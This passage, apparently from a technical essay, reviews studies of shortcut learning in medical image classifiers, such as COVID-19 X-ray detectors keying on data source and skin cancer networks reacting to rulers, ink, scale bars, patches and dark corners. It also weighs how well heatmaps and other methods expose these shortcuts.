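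In another experiment, they trained AlexNet to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, but left one of the three older collections out of training and tested on it. No patient had images in both the training and test sets, and in a stricter version, neither did any uploading doctor. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH collection left out and 0.62 with CheXpert left out. For the children's collection it was 0.42, or 0.36 in the stricter version. An AUC of 0.36 means that the model rated a child without COVID-19 as more likely to have it than a COVID-19 patient in 64% of pairs.

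Their explanation for a result so far below 0.5 is plausible. The GitHub images come from many hospitals and have no uniform look, unlike the images in each of the other collections. The network learned to recognise the two negative collections in its training data and classified anything that looked different as COVID-19, and the children's X-rays looked the most different.

### A review of the papers and an exchange of sources

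In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed papers from January to early October 2020 on models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. Their search returned 2,212 papers, of which they judged 415 relevant from the title or abstract. They then excluded papers that documented their methods too poorly, which left 61. In the preprint of the review, which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2021, they conclude that none of the 61 models was of potential clinical use.

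Of the 61 papers, 47 had only an internal test and 13 had an external one. In one of those 13, the supposedly external collection already contained both datasets used for training. This is an easy mistake because public collections often reuse one another's images. Roberts and colleagues rated the choice of patients as a high risk of bias in 45 papers. In 13, the COVID-19 patients and the controls differed markedly, for instance because the controls were children. A high risk of bias does not show that a particular network used a shortcut, and the reviewers did not test the networks themselves.

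In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) tested the already trained COVID-Net and four standard networks they trained themselves. They used two datasets. The first came from BIMCV and included both positive and negative patients, each with a laboratory test on the day of the X-ray. The second was a newer version of COVIDx. Every test set had 300 positive and 300 negative images.

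COVID-Net found 77% of the COVID-19 cases in COVIDx, and 99% of the images it flagged were positive. On BIMCV it found only 41% of the cases, and 55% of the flagged images were positive. By those figures, it flagged about 123 of the 300 ill patients and 101 of the 300 healthy ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Heatmaps from this family of networks had been offered as proof that the networks made sound decisions. According to the Allen School, several hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

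Dhont and colleagues also trained networks on BIMCV's positives and COVIDx's negatives, tested them on COVIDx's positives and BIMCV's negatives, and then repeated this the other way round. A network that detects the disease should be largely unaffected, but one that relies on the source should give each BIMCV test image the label that BIMCV images had in training, which is now wrong. The paper reports the share of cases found and the share of flagged images that were correct, which together give a rough estimate of how often that happened.

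| Network | BIMCV negatives called positive, after training with BIMCV as the positives | BIMCV positives called negative, after training with BIMCV as the negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 98% | 95% |
| ResNet50 | 95% | 92% |
| InceptionV3 | 98% | 96% |
| DenseNet201 | about 100% | 96% |

The networks almost always classified BIMCV's images by their source, and whether the patient was ill made little difference. The pattern is weaker on COVIDx's images, which makes sense because COVIDx's positives and negatives come from different collections, so a network trained on one group has not seen the source of the other.

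### Heatmaps that pointed to the text

Dhont and colleagues made heatmaps for the four standard networks with XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. The brightest regions were often outside the lungs, frequently in places where text or symbols can appear. Someone who saw only these maps would probably have advised removing the text.

The researchers went further by setting every pixel outside the lungs to zero and retraining the networks. On COVIDx, the retrained networks found 80 to 87% of cases, about the same as before, and their external results remained poor. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast or noise, and not from embedded text. The experiment shows that such differences can produce the bias, but not that the original networks used them, because those networks may have relied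 on the text instead. The outline of the lungs also remained visible and may have carried information about the patients or their position.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also supports the explanation, using networks that each respond to a single image property to check whether that property alone separates a dataset's COVID-19 images from the others. Sharpness and contrast each separated them in COVIDx, but neither did in BIMCV and two further collections curated by medical professionals. Because the method tests the data, developers can use it to find shortcuts before they have a classifier to explain.

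The heatmaps also looked equally suspicious whether or not a network kept its performance on images from a new source. The networks that Dhont and colleagues trained on BIMCV alone had modest but stable results, finding 59 to 71% of cases internally and 57 to 72% on COVIDx. Yet their heatmaps highlighted regions outside the lungs too. These networks may have relied on a shortcut that exists in both datasets, as DeGrave and colleagues would warn. But retraining them on the lungs alone changed their results little, so they at least did not need a shortcut outside the lungs.

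*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a detector by Bassi and Attux that used only the segmented lungs. Its heatmaps agreed with the areas that radiologists considered important, but comparing its internal and external performance still revealed a bias from the database.

The modest results on BIMCV are probably closer to what these networks could do at the time. The dataset's negative group included other kinds of pneumonia, and some of its COVID-19 patients may have had no visible signs in the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni mention a detector by Castiglioni and colleagues, trained on 250 COVID-19 images and 250 others that the team had collected itself. It reached an AUC of 0.80. DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative patients.

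### Text in a pretrained model

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues later used the same mixture of collections to test foundation models. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025), they asked whether a pretrained network can learn a shortcut before anyone trains it on a diagnosis. The details are in the preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024).

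The researchers fitted a linear classifier to embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match radiology images with their captions. The training data were 272 COVID-positive and 168 COVID-negative images from the GitHub collection, and 2,552 negative images from the NIH. The test set had 70 positive images, all from GitHub, and 70 negative ones, 45 from the NIH and 25 from GitHub. Unlike most data from 2020, this dataset includes negatives from the same source as the positives, so we can see how the classifier behaves when an image's source doesn't determine its label.

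The classifier's sensitivity and specificity averaged 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub images alone. It labelled all 45 NIH patients as negative, but it also labelled as positive 10 of the 25 GitHub patients who did not have COVID-19, a false positive rate of 40%. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

For comparison, a rule that flags every GitHub image would find all 70 cases and wrongly flag 25 of the 70 negatives, for an average accuracy of 82%. Knowing only an image's source is therefore enough to reach most of the headline figure. The classifier did not flag all 25 of those negatives, however, so it was not simply following that rule.

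To look for the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from a network's output and passes it backwards layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, until it reaches the pixels. A pretrained model has no diagnosis to explain, so they explained the similarity of two images instead. If Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the embedding of image x, the similarity is Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′), and their method, BiLRP, divides it among pairs of regions:

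BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means that the value of every region in one image is multiplied by the value of every region in the other. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for printed text and one for haze in the lungs. If the text number is 3 in one X-ray and 2 in the other, and the haze number is 1 in both, the similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. BiLRP assigns 6 of this to the pair of text regions and 1 to the pair of lungs.

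For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the similarity came mainly from text-like annotations in both images. Ordinary LRP maps of the final classifier also showed annotations as evidence for COVID-19. In the negative images, marks in the upper right corner counted as evidence against it. Kauffmann and colleagues think this explains the false positives. The NIH images make up 94% of the negative training images and have their marks in a consistent place, so the classifier learned to treat those marks as evidence against COVID-19, but the GitHub images of patients without COVID-19 don't have them.

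The maps were practical here because the researchers could make them without knowing which collection each image came from. Anyone who knew the sources could have found the 40% by counting errors separately for each one. PubMedCLIP may have focused on text because it was trained to match images with their captions, and printed words in an image can help with that. The original CLIP was trained on the same task and also reads text in everyday photographs.

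They tested the explanation on CLIP. CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when they inserted a logo into every image. When they removed the feature maps that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%. They report no such fix for PubMedCLIP and did not erase the annotations from the X-rays, so the link between the text and the false COVID-19 diagnoses rests on the heatmaps and the pattern of errors.

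## Surgical ink and rulers in skin cancer classifiers

Photographs of skin lesions often include a ruler or surgical ink, because dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them and surgeons mark a lesion before they cut it out. Like a chest drain on an X-ray, a ruler or an ink mark can therefore reveal what a doctor already thinks about the patient's condition in any hospital where doctors have the same habits.

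### What the Stanford team reported about rulers

The best-known story of this kind concerns a Stanford University classifier. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a network on 129,450 images of 2,032 skin diseases. They compared it with at least 21 dermatologists on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The network's AUC was above 0.91 in all three tasks, two of which were telling melanomas from benign moles, and it did better than most of the dermatologists.

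The paper doesn't mention rulers, but it includes heatmaps for nine images, one from each group of diseases. The researchers made them by computing plain gradients of the network's loss, which measures its error, instead of its score. They concluded that the network "fixates most of its attention on the lesions themselves" and ignores the background. Nine images are too few to rule out that the network relied on rulers, especially if none of them contains a ruler.

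The Daily Beast reported in 2017 that the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, explained in an interview that dermatologists tend to get out a ruler only when a lesion concerns them. He made the same point in an interview for Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) then reported the problem in the scientific literature, in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a commentary on two letters to a dermatology journal. They wrote that their algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant", and that images with rulers were more often malignant in their dataset.

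The team does not say in any of these accounts how many images had a ruler, how many of those were malignant, or how far a ruler moved the score. It doesn't mention a heatmap either. Someone may have noticed the pattern while going through false alarms, or may have made heatmaps that were never published. The claim is plausible, and the people who built the network were well placed to notice the pattern, but the published accounts include no data to support it.

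Rulers also can't explain all of the network's performance. By the earlier formula for a yes-or-no feature, ranking images by rulers alone gives an AUC of 0.91 only if the share of images with a ruler is 82 percentage points higher among malignant images than among benign ones, for example 90% against 8%. Novoa said only that images with rulers were more likely to be malignant on average.

Even a modest reliance on rulers could matter in a smartphone app, which was the use the team had in mind. Someone who photographs a mole at home probably won't put a ruler beside it, so a network that treats rulers as a sign of cancer may score the mole too low.

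### How the remark grew

In *AI and the ruler*, a post on the blog Weird Universe, Alex (2023) traced the story to the 2018 commentary and printed the original passage beside a later version. In the later version, examining the model's "saliency methods" revealed that a ruler was "the single most influential thing" it was looking for. The later version added both the heatmaps and the claim that the ruler mattered most. The commentary says only that the network "appeared more likely" to call images with rulers malignant.

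*When AI flags the ruler, not the tumor* (2021) is presented as an argument against black-box AI. *Ruler* (2024), a doctor's blog post, describes the network as a "ruler detector" that reports cancer whenever a ruler is present. Such a network could have matched dermatologists only if nearly all the cancers, and hardly any of the benign lesions, had been photographed with a ruler.

The added heatmap matters here because it credits the method with a discovery for which there is no published record. And if someone at Stanford did see a bright ruler on a heatmap, that would have been weaker evidence than it sounds. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a pipeline for skin diagnosis that uses GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on HAM10000. This is a public collection of dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lighted magnifier held against the skin. The maps consistently highlighted a ruler in the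 upper right corner. The explanation given is that GradCAM++ responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. If that is correct, a ruler could look important on such a map even when the classifier hardly uses it. (The researchers dealt with it by setting the top 30% and right 40% of the map to zero. This takes the ruler out of the heatmap but does not by itself change what the classifier has learned.)

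Rulers are common enough in public data to be worth checking. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found ruler marks in 3,445 (14%) of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a widely used dermoscopic collection, and ink in 621 (2.5%). They don't break these counts down by diagnosis, so the counts can't show whether a ruler predicts cancer in this collection. But they also published a mask for each artifact, an image marking its exact location. Anyone could now match the masks with the diagnoses and calculate how strongly rulers are associated with cancer, a figure missing from the Stanford story.

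### The same moles before and after marking

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested experimentally how surgical ink affects a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 benign moles, marked the skin with gentian violet, a dye surgeons use for this purpose, and photographed the same moles again. They added the ink digitally to images of 23 melanomas, presumably because most of those patients had already had surgery. Finally, they cropped the images to remove the ink.

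The network gives each lesion a melanoma score between 0 and 1. The mean score of the benign moles rose from 0.16 without ink to 0.54 with it. The last column of the table shows the specificities as numbers of patients.

| Images of the 107 benign moles | Specificity | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without ink | 84.1% | 17 |
| With ink | 45.8% | 58 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 97.2% | 3 |

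Since both sets of photographs show the same moles, differences between patients can't explain the 41 extra false alarms. The ink must have changed the classifier's label from benign to suspicious for at least 41 moles, and for more if it changed any labels the other way.

A 2026 poster from the dermatology department in Heidelberg, where Winkler works, gives a rough idea of how often a classifier's answer changes between photographs of the same mole. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues tested the commercial network Moleanalyzer-Pro on 2,744 images of 385 lesions, photographed repeatedly at two zoom levels and in different rotations. The predicted class changed in 7.5% of cases, and the score moved up or down by an average of 0.10. In the ink experiment, at least 38% of the moles changed class and the mean score rose by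 0.38. Chance differences between photographs would leave the mean about the same, because they would push some scores up and others down.

If cropping the images had only removed the ink, false alarms should have fallen from 58 to about 17, but they fell to 3. Cropping also removes hair and surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, and some of this evidently helped. The drop from 58 to 3 therefore overstates the effect of the ink, and the rise from 17 to 58 is the better measure.

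This design is an edit test carried out on the patient's skin instead of on a computer. At least in the images of the moles, the ink was there when the doctor took the picture, so a pasted patch can't have affected the network's output. The design also yields a count of misclassified patients, which the marker swaps on COVID-19 X-rays did not. It can't find an artifact that nobody has thought of, since someone had to suspect the ink before marking 107 people with it.

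The sensitivity result is less informative because the ink on the melanomas was added digitally, and because ink that raises every score is unlikely to make the classifier miss a melanoma. The harm is to people with benign moles, who may have an unnecessary excision. Clinics can largely avoid this by photographing the mole before marking the skin.

### Four heatmaps beside 107 pairs

The ink study also includes heatmaps made with the plain gradient. The ink hardly shows up in two of the printed heatmaps and dominates two others.

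The paired photographs had already shown that ink raises the score and by how much. The two heatmaps dominated by ink suggest that in those images the network was responding to the violet strokes themselves rather than, for instance, to a slight change in how the lesion looked after someone had drawn beside it. This evidence is useful, although that explanation was hardly in doubt.

On average, surgical markings more than tripled the score, but a reader who saw only the two maps that do not highlight ink could easily conclude that the network ignores it. Ink may have made little difference to those two lesions' scores. It may instead have already pushed the scores as far as it could, in which case the plain gradient misses its effect, as with the bright marker in the section on COVID-19 detectors. The heatmap alone cannot distinguish these two cases, but comparing each lesion's scores with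 and without ink would.

### Does the network think ink means melanoma, or does ink look like melanoma?

Winkler and colleagues suggested that ink had appeared more often in the network's training images of melanomas than in those of moles. This is plausible, since surgeons often mark suspicious lesions, but it was a conjecture. Counting how many of the melanoma and mole images contain ink would test it.

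Alternatively, a network might raise its score for gentian violet strokes because they resemble the pigment of melanomas, which are often dark with patches of blue or black. This could happen even if ink was equally common on every kind of lesion in training. In that case the ink would still cause false alarms, but it would not be a shortcut in the sense used here, because it would not have predicted the label. Balancing the training images would therefore do little good.

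Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two in *Global Saliency*. They trained a second network to find ink, and it detected ink in 8,319 of their 12,563 ordinary clinical photographs of skin lesions. That is two thirds, far more than the 2.5% in ISIC 2019. Ink appeared in 58% of the photographs of melanomas and 48% of those of benign moles, but in 74% for basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, and 76% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous rough patch.

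To get from single heatmaps to a statement about the whole collection, they averaged each map over the ink:

m = (1/|A|) Σₚ g(p), summing over the pixels p in A

Here A is the set of pixels with ink, |A| is the number of those pixels, and g(p) is the heatmap's value at pixel p. They then averaged m over all images with the same diagnosis. Ink got the most weight in images of melanoma, and possibly also in images of benign moles and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless brown growth.

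Ink rates alone don't readily explain that, since basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis had more ink than melanoma. Pfau and colleagues therefore propose that the resemblance between ink and pigment accounts for the difference, and add that this needs further experiments. The ink rates may not refute the shortcut explanation, because a network mostly has to tell melanomas from moles, and ink is more common in melanomas than in moles. But the difference is slight, and ranking melanomas against moles by ink alone would give an AUC of 0.55.

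Other results from the same study suggest that ink has a real but limited effect. As the researchers included images with more heatmap weight on the ink, accuracy rose for melanomas and seborrheic keratoses but fell for all other diagnoses. This would be expected if ink pushes the network towards the first two diagnoses, whether or not they are correct. When Pfau and colleagues replaced everything except the ink with the image's average colour, the network kept its original answer for 52% of the images. It may have defaulted to a common answer for some of these, but the lesion was gone from all of them.

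They then trained a network on images in which every diagnosis had ink in 66% of cases. The weight on ink varied less between diagnoses, but the change was not statistically significant, so the balanced network could not be clearly distinguished from the original by its heatmaps. The AUCs, averaged over the diagnoses, were as follows:

| Training images | Test images with ink | Test images without ink |
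| --- | --- | --- |
| Original ink rates | 0.744 | 0.773 |
| Equal ink rates | 0.746 | 0.744 |

Balancing closed the gap, but almost entirely by making the network worse on images without ink. One likely reason is that the researchers had to discard many of those images to even out the rates.

### Scale bars from different manufacturers

The Heidelberg team also tested the effect of rulers. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues ran Moleanalyzer-Pro on images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, the same numbers as in the ink study. They digitally added scale bars in the styles of different manufacturers, which gave six sets of images with a bar and one without, or 910 images in all. Only the bar changed within each comparison. The Stanford accounts did not include an experiment of this kind.

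Without a bar, the network had a specificity of 87.9%, or 13 false alarms among the 107 moles. Four of the six bars lowered the specificity significantly. The mildest of the four lowered it to 43.9%, or 60 false alarms, and the worst lowered it to 0%, with the network flagging every mole.

The bars did not significantly change sensitivity, which stayed between 87.0% and 95.7% (20 to 22 of the 23 melanomas). With so few melanomas, the study could have missed a moderate change. With the worst bar, at least one melanoma must have stayed below the threshold while all 107 benign moles were above it, so the bar did more than raise every score by the same amount.

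Only two bars significantly lowered the AUC, from 0.953 to between 0.520 and 0.848. With the other two harmful bars, the network apparently still ranked most melanomas above most moles, but far too many moles now scored above the threshold. A clinic could partly correct for this by raising the threshold if all its images had the same bar, but not if only some had one. For example, if a fifth of a clinic's moles had the bar that lowers specificity from 87.9% to 43.9%, overall specificity would be 0.8 × 87.9 + 0.2 × 43.9 = 79.1%, and a higher threshold would risk missing melanomas in the images without a bar.

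The abstract bases these findings on the scores and mentions no heatmaps. The experiment also doesn't show why the bars had such an effect. A dermatologist chooses to use a ruler, but a scale bar often comes with the device and may appear in every image it takes, so its presence isn't necessarily related to how worrying the lesion is. The network may have learned to associate some bars with melanoma, perhaps because they came from clinics that treat more cancer. Or it may have seen hardly any bars of that style in training and reacted unpredictably. The researchers advise leaving scale bars out of images meant for such a network unless its developers have taken specific countermeasures.

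### Later tests of marketed networks

The same department has continued to test marketed networks for other sensitivities. *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, by Kommoss, Winkler and colleagues, examined the effect of dark corners. The 2026 poster by Zimmermann and colleagues is the more recent check on Moleanalyzer-Pro, and its results are fairly good, with a sensitivity of 91.9%, a specificity of 87.8% and an AUC of 0.947 on the first image of each lesion. But the repeated photographs varied only in zoom, rotation and small differences between shots, so the results don't show whether the current version still gives higher scores when ink or a scale bar is in the image.

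Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) tested a market-approved network at two Australian clinics, on the Gold Coast and in Townsville, and got much worse results. Its sensitivity was 63.2%, its specificity 53.9% and its AUC about 0.61. This study didn't test the effect of artifacts either, so rulers, ink, or a different mix of lesions or cameras could all have contributed to the poor specificity. Separating these causes would require pairs of images like those from Heidelberg.

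## Coloured patches, dark corners and images with the lesion removed

The ink and scale bar experiments each tested an artifact that someone already suspected. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested for all artifacts at once by hiding the lesion and training a network on what was left of the image.

The team used 2,594 images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. ISIC gathers dermoscopic photographs from clinics in many countries and has supplied the images for a research competition since 2016. The clinics use different devices and practices, so the photographs also show rulers, ink, hair, gel bubbles, dark corners and coloured patches stuck to the skin.

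### A black box over the lesion

The researchers removed information in three steps and trained new networks after each one. First they painted the lesion black, which left its outline visible. Then they covered the outline with a black rectangle, which still showed the lesion's size. Finally they enlarged every rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of a 299 by 299 image. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, a 2020 follow-up by some of the same researchers (Bissoto, Valle and Avila), lists the AUCs.

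| What the network saw | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion painted black | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |

A network given images with the lesion removed should do little better than guessing, and when the researchers gave it entirely black images, its AUC was exactly 0.5. The AUC of 0.71 must therefore come from the surroundings or the rectangle itself. The experiment shows this without a heatmap, because the images contain nothing else the network could use. For comparison, 157 German dermatologists had reached 0.67 on 100 ISIC images with the lesion fully visible, though these were different images.

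With the lesion hidden, the network did as well on the Atlas (second column) as on ISIC, so whatever cues it used were present in both collections. An external test on the Atlas would therefore not have exposed an ordinary classifier's reliance on those cues.

Some of these cues may be medically sound, since the skin around a mole can show a patient's age or years of sun exposure. But the follow-up found that part of the signal does not come from the skin. The researchers replaced everything around the rectangle with the same average picture, which left little except the rectangle's position and size. The AUC was still 0.598 on ISIC and 0.641 on the Atlas. They had centred each rectangle on its lesion, so its position showed where in the frame the photographer had placed the lesion.

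They also labelled seven kinds of artifact by hand in all the images, and found only modest correlations with the diagnosis. They concluded that the network was either combining many weak cues or, more probably, using differences in equipment and procedure that people can't see. Heatmaps did not help them decide, because guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient, failed on their network and the Grad-CAM maps were too coarse.

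None of this shows how much a network relies on the surroundings when it can also see the lesion. Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, in *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, ran the reverse test on 7,818 ISIC images. Blacking out a border that made up 30% of the image and retraining lowered the AUC only from 0.948 to 0.937. Cropping the image to the lesion gave 0.955. The surroundings can evidently support a fair guess, but they add little once the lesion is visible. (Nunnari and his co-authors also used Grad-CAM, and found that networks tended to focus on healthy skin when they found no sign of malignancy. A bright patch of skin on the heatmap of a benign mole may therefore mean only that the lesion offered nothing to highlight.)

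### Patches that only benign lesions have

Coloured patches, one of the seven artifacts, are a much more reliable shortcut in the wider archive. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) report that about half of the benign images show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. They used 21,654 images, 2,282 of them malignant.

The archive pools images from different contributors, so one contributor's habit can produce this pattern. The most likely source is the Study of Nevi in Children, an American project that photographed schoolchildren's moles. Melanoma is very rare at that age, so a sticker used in such a study would appear almost only beside benign moles.

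Ranking every lesion without a patch above every lesion with one gives an AUC of 0.75 by the earlier formula for a yes-or-no feature. Yet the correlation between patch and diagnosis is only about −0.31, because malignant lesions are so rare that roughly four in five lesions without a patch are still benign. A feature can therefore be a useful shortcut even if its correlation with the diagnosis is modest, like those in the hand-labelled images.

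Rieger and colleagues found the patches without heatmaps, using a program that divided each image into segments of similar colour and picked out those whose colour was far from that of light skin. Grad-CAM maps for a network trained in the ordinary way then highlighted the patches.

Their remedy uses attribution during training. A method called contextual decomposition splits the network's score into β, the part due to a chosen region, and γ, the rest. Training then minimises

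classification error + λ · Σ |β(patch)|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a benign score of 5 owes 3 points to the patch and 2 to everything else, the penalty pushes the 3 towards zero and leaves the 2 alone. (The actual method first converts the scores to probabilities.)

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
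| Patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Penalty on the patches | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The gain is small, and discarding the patched images gives half of it. The difference between 0.87 and 0.93 is probably not the value of the shortcut, because the network in the second row had never seen a patch in training and still ranked the patched moles below the cancers almost perfectly. About half of the benign test images have a patch, so its overall AUC of 0.93 is roughly the average of 0.88 and an AUC of 0.98 for the patched images. These moles are probably easy to recognise as benign, as children's moles may well be, although the unfamiliar bright colour could also have lowered their scores by accident.

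The patients at risk are those with both a melanoma and a patch, and this test set has no such cases. Nauta and colleagues created some by inserting patches into images of malignant lesions. Misdiagnoses rose significantly, according to a summary in *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024). This test is better evidence of harm than the heatmaps or the AUCs above.

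A network could also, in principle, satisfy a penalty on its explanations and keep using the patch. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) cites research showing that a network can be altered so that its heatmaps change almost arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same. Rieger and colleagues checked their result with Grad-CAM, a different method from the one they had penalised, which lessens this worry but doesn't remove it. The penalty also requires someone to locate the artifact first, as Wegley and colleagues have since done for rulers and ink in ISIC 2019.

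### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

A person who looks through a few heatmaps can easily miss an artifact that appears in one image out of twenty. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, which groups the heatmaps automatically.

1. The software computes a heatmap for every image of one class, usually by layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Kauffmann and colleagues later applied to COVID-19 images.
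2. It compares the heatmaps in pairs and links each to its most similar neighbours. The links form a table A, with a 1 for linked pairs and a 0 for the others.
3. It computes the matrix L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D lists how many links each heatmap has. The number of eigenvalues of L at or near zero indicates how many separate groups there are.
4. The matching eigenvectors give each heatmap a few coordinates, and a standard clustering program uses these to assign it to a group.
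5. A person looks at examples from each group and decides whether the network's strategy makes sense.

Suppose three heatmaps are bright over the lesion and three are bright over a patch, and each is linked only to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The two zeros indicate two groups, and the person in the last step would see that the heatmaps in one group are bright over a patch.

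Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on an older type of classifier trained on everyday photographs. The horse pictures fell into four groups. The heatmaps highlighted horses with riders in one group, hurdles and other riding scenery in another, and a photographer's source tag in the other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made the classifier label it a horse. They had already seen the tag on individual heatmaps, but the method also helped them find that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square. They had missed this when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye.

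Anders and colleagues extended the method to collections with many classes by adding a score for how clearly the groups separate, so that people can start with the most suspicious classes. They tested it on handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of the examples of each of the ten digits in turn. The score was high for six of them but close to zero for the digit 8, although the network in that test often mistook other coloured digits for an 8. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, though a low score is only weak evidence that the class has no artifact. The most distinct group also isn't always the one that reveals the artifact. Among photographs of swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups were ordinary, and the suspicious one, which consisted of bare male torsos, came third.

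Anders and colleagues also studied artifacts in ISIC 2019, including its coloured "bandaids". Rieger and colleagues, whom they cite, had already described these patches and counted how unevenly they were split between the classes. Clustering could add evidence that a given network treats images with patches differently, and a list of the affected images. Anders and colleagues use such lists for repairs. They find the direction in the network's internal features that separates images with the artifact from those without, then set every image's value along that direction to the average of the clean images. This needs no retraining, but it also removes any medical information along that direction.

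### Dark corners

A dermatoscope has a round lens, so photographs taken through it often have black corners. Photographers can avoid this by zooming in, unless the lesion is too large to fit. Since melanomas tend to be larger than moles, dark corners may be more common in photographs of melanomas for that reason alone. Based on Pewton and colleagues' figures, about 42% of the melanomas in their initial collection had dark corners, compared with 12% of the other lesions. Ranking the images by dark corners alone would give an AUC of 0.65.

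Pewton and colleagues trained a network only on images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images that had them. Where the corners were large, it called nearly everything a melanoma, with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.01. They suggest that the corners resemble the dark brown or black of a melanoma. Pfau and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for ink, but here the network can't have learned to associate the artifact with cancer, because it saw no dark corners in training. The corners therefore caused false alarms without being a learned shortcut.

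When the researchers filled in the large corners with colours from the neighbouring skin, specificity rose to as much as 0.50, while sensitivity fell to 0.72. The AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.68, still far below the 0.88 the network reached on images without dark corners, so the images with large corners must be harder to classify for other reasons too. Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial network, was more robust. In a test described by Pewton and colleagues, small and medium corners made little difference to it and only large ones lowered specificity.

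For each test image, they also took the average brightness of the Grad-CAM map inside the lens's circle and subtracted its average brightness in the dark region. A negative number means the map highlights the corners more than the skin. They compared the first network with two others, trained on images to which they had added artificial corners with either hard or soft edges. These are the results for large corners.

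| Training images | Brightness inside minus corners | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No corners | −48 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Hard-edged corners added | +24 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Soft-edged corners added | +9 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Pewton and colleagues report a good correlation between heatmap brightness and measures such as accuracy, but the table only partly supports this. The first network's heatmaps do indicate a serious problem. The second network has the most reassuring heatmaps of the three, yet it wrongly flags 87% of the harmless lesions. The third correctly identifies most of the harmless lesions but misses 61% of the melanomas, and its heatmaps don't reflect this difference. Measuring every heatmap is still fairer than printing a few, and it makes this comparison possible.

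Many of the dark regions also contained faint patterns, visible at higher contrast, that spread from the edge of the circle. The researchers think these may be light leaking from the dermatoscope.

### Altered images, read by dermatologists

Patches and dark corners have a definite place in the image, but the colour of the lighting and many of the signs that dermatologists use do not. This was the main reason the group behind the COVID-19 audit turned to counterfactual images for skin classifiers. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues argue that a heatmap can mark a lesion as important without showing whether its darkness, number of colours or pigment pattern made the difference, since all three occupy the same pixels.

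They audited five classifiers: DeepDerm (a reproduction of the Stanford network), an academic model called ModelDerm, two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), and a network modelled on the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. For each classifier, they trained generative models to produce two versions of a photograph, one that it would call benign and one malignant. Training rewarded versions that looked realistic, stayed close to the original and moved the classifier's score as intended. Unlike the CycleGAN in the COVID-19 study, these generators learned from the classifier itself, and the team adjusted the method to discourage changes that did not affect the score. Comparing two generated images, rather than a generated image with a real one, also cancels out quirks that the generator adds to every image.

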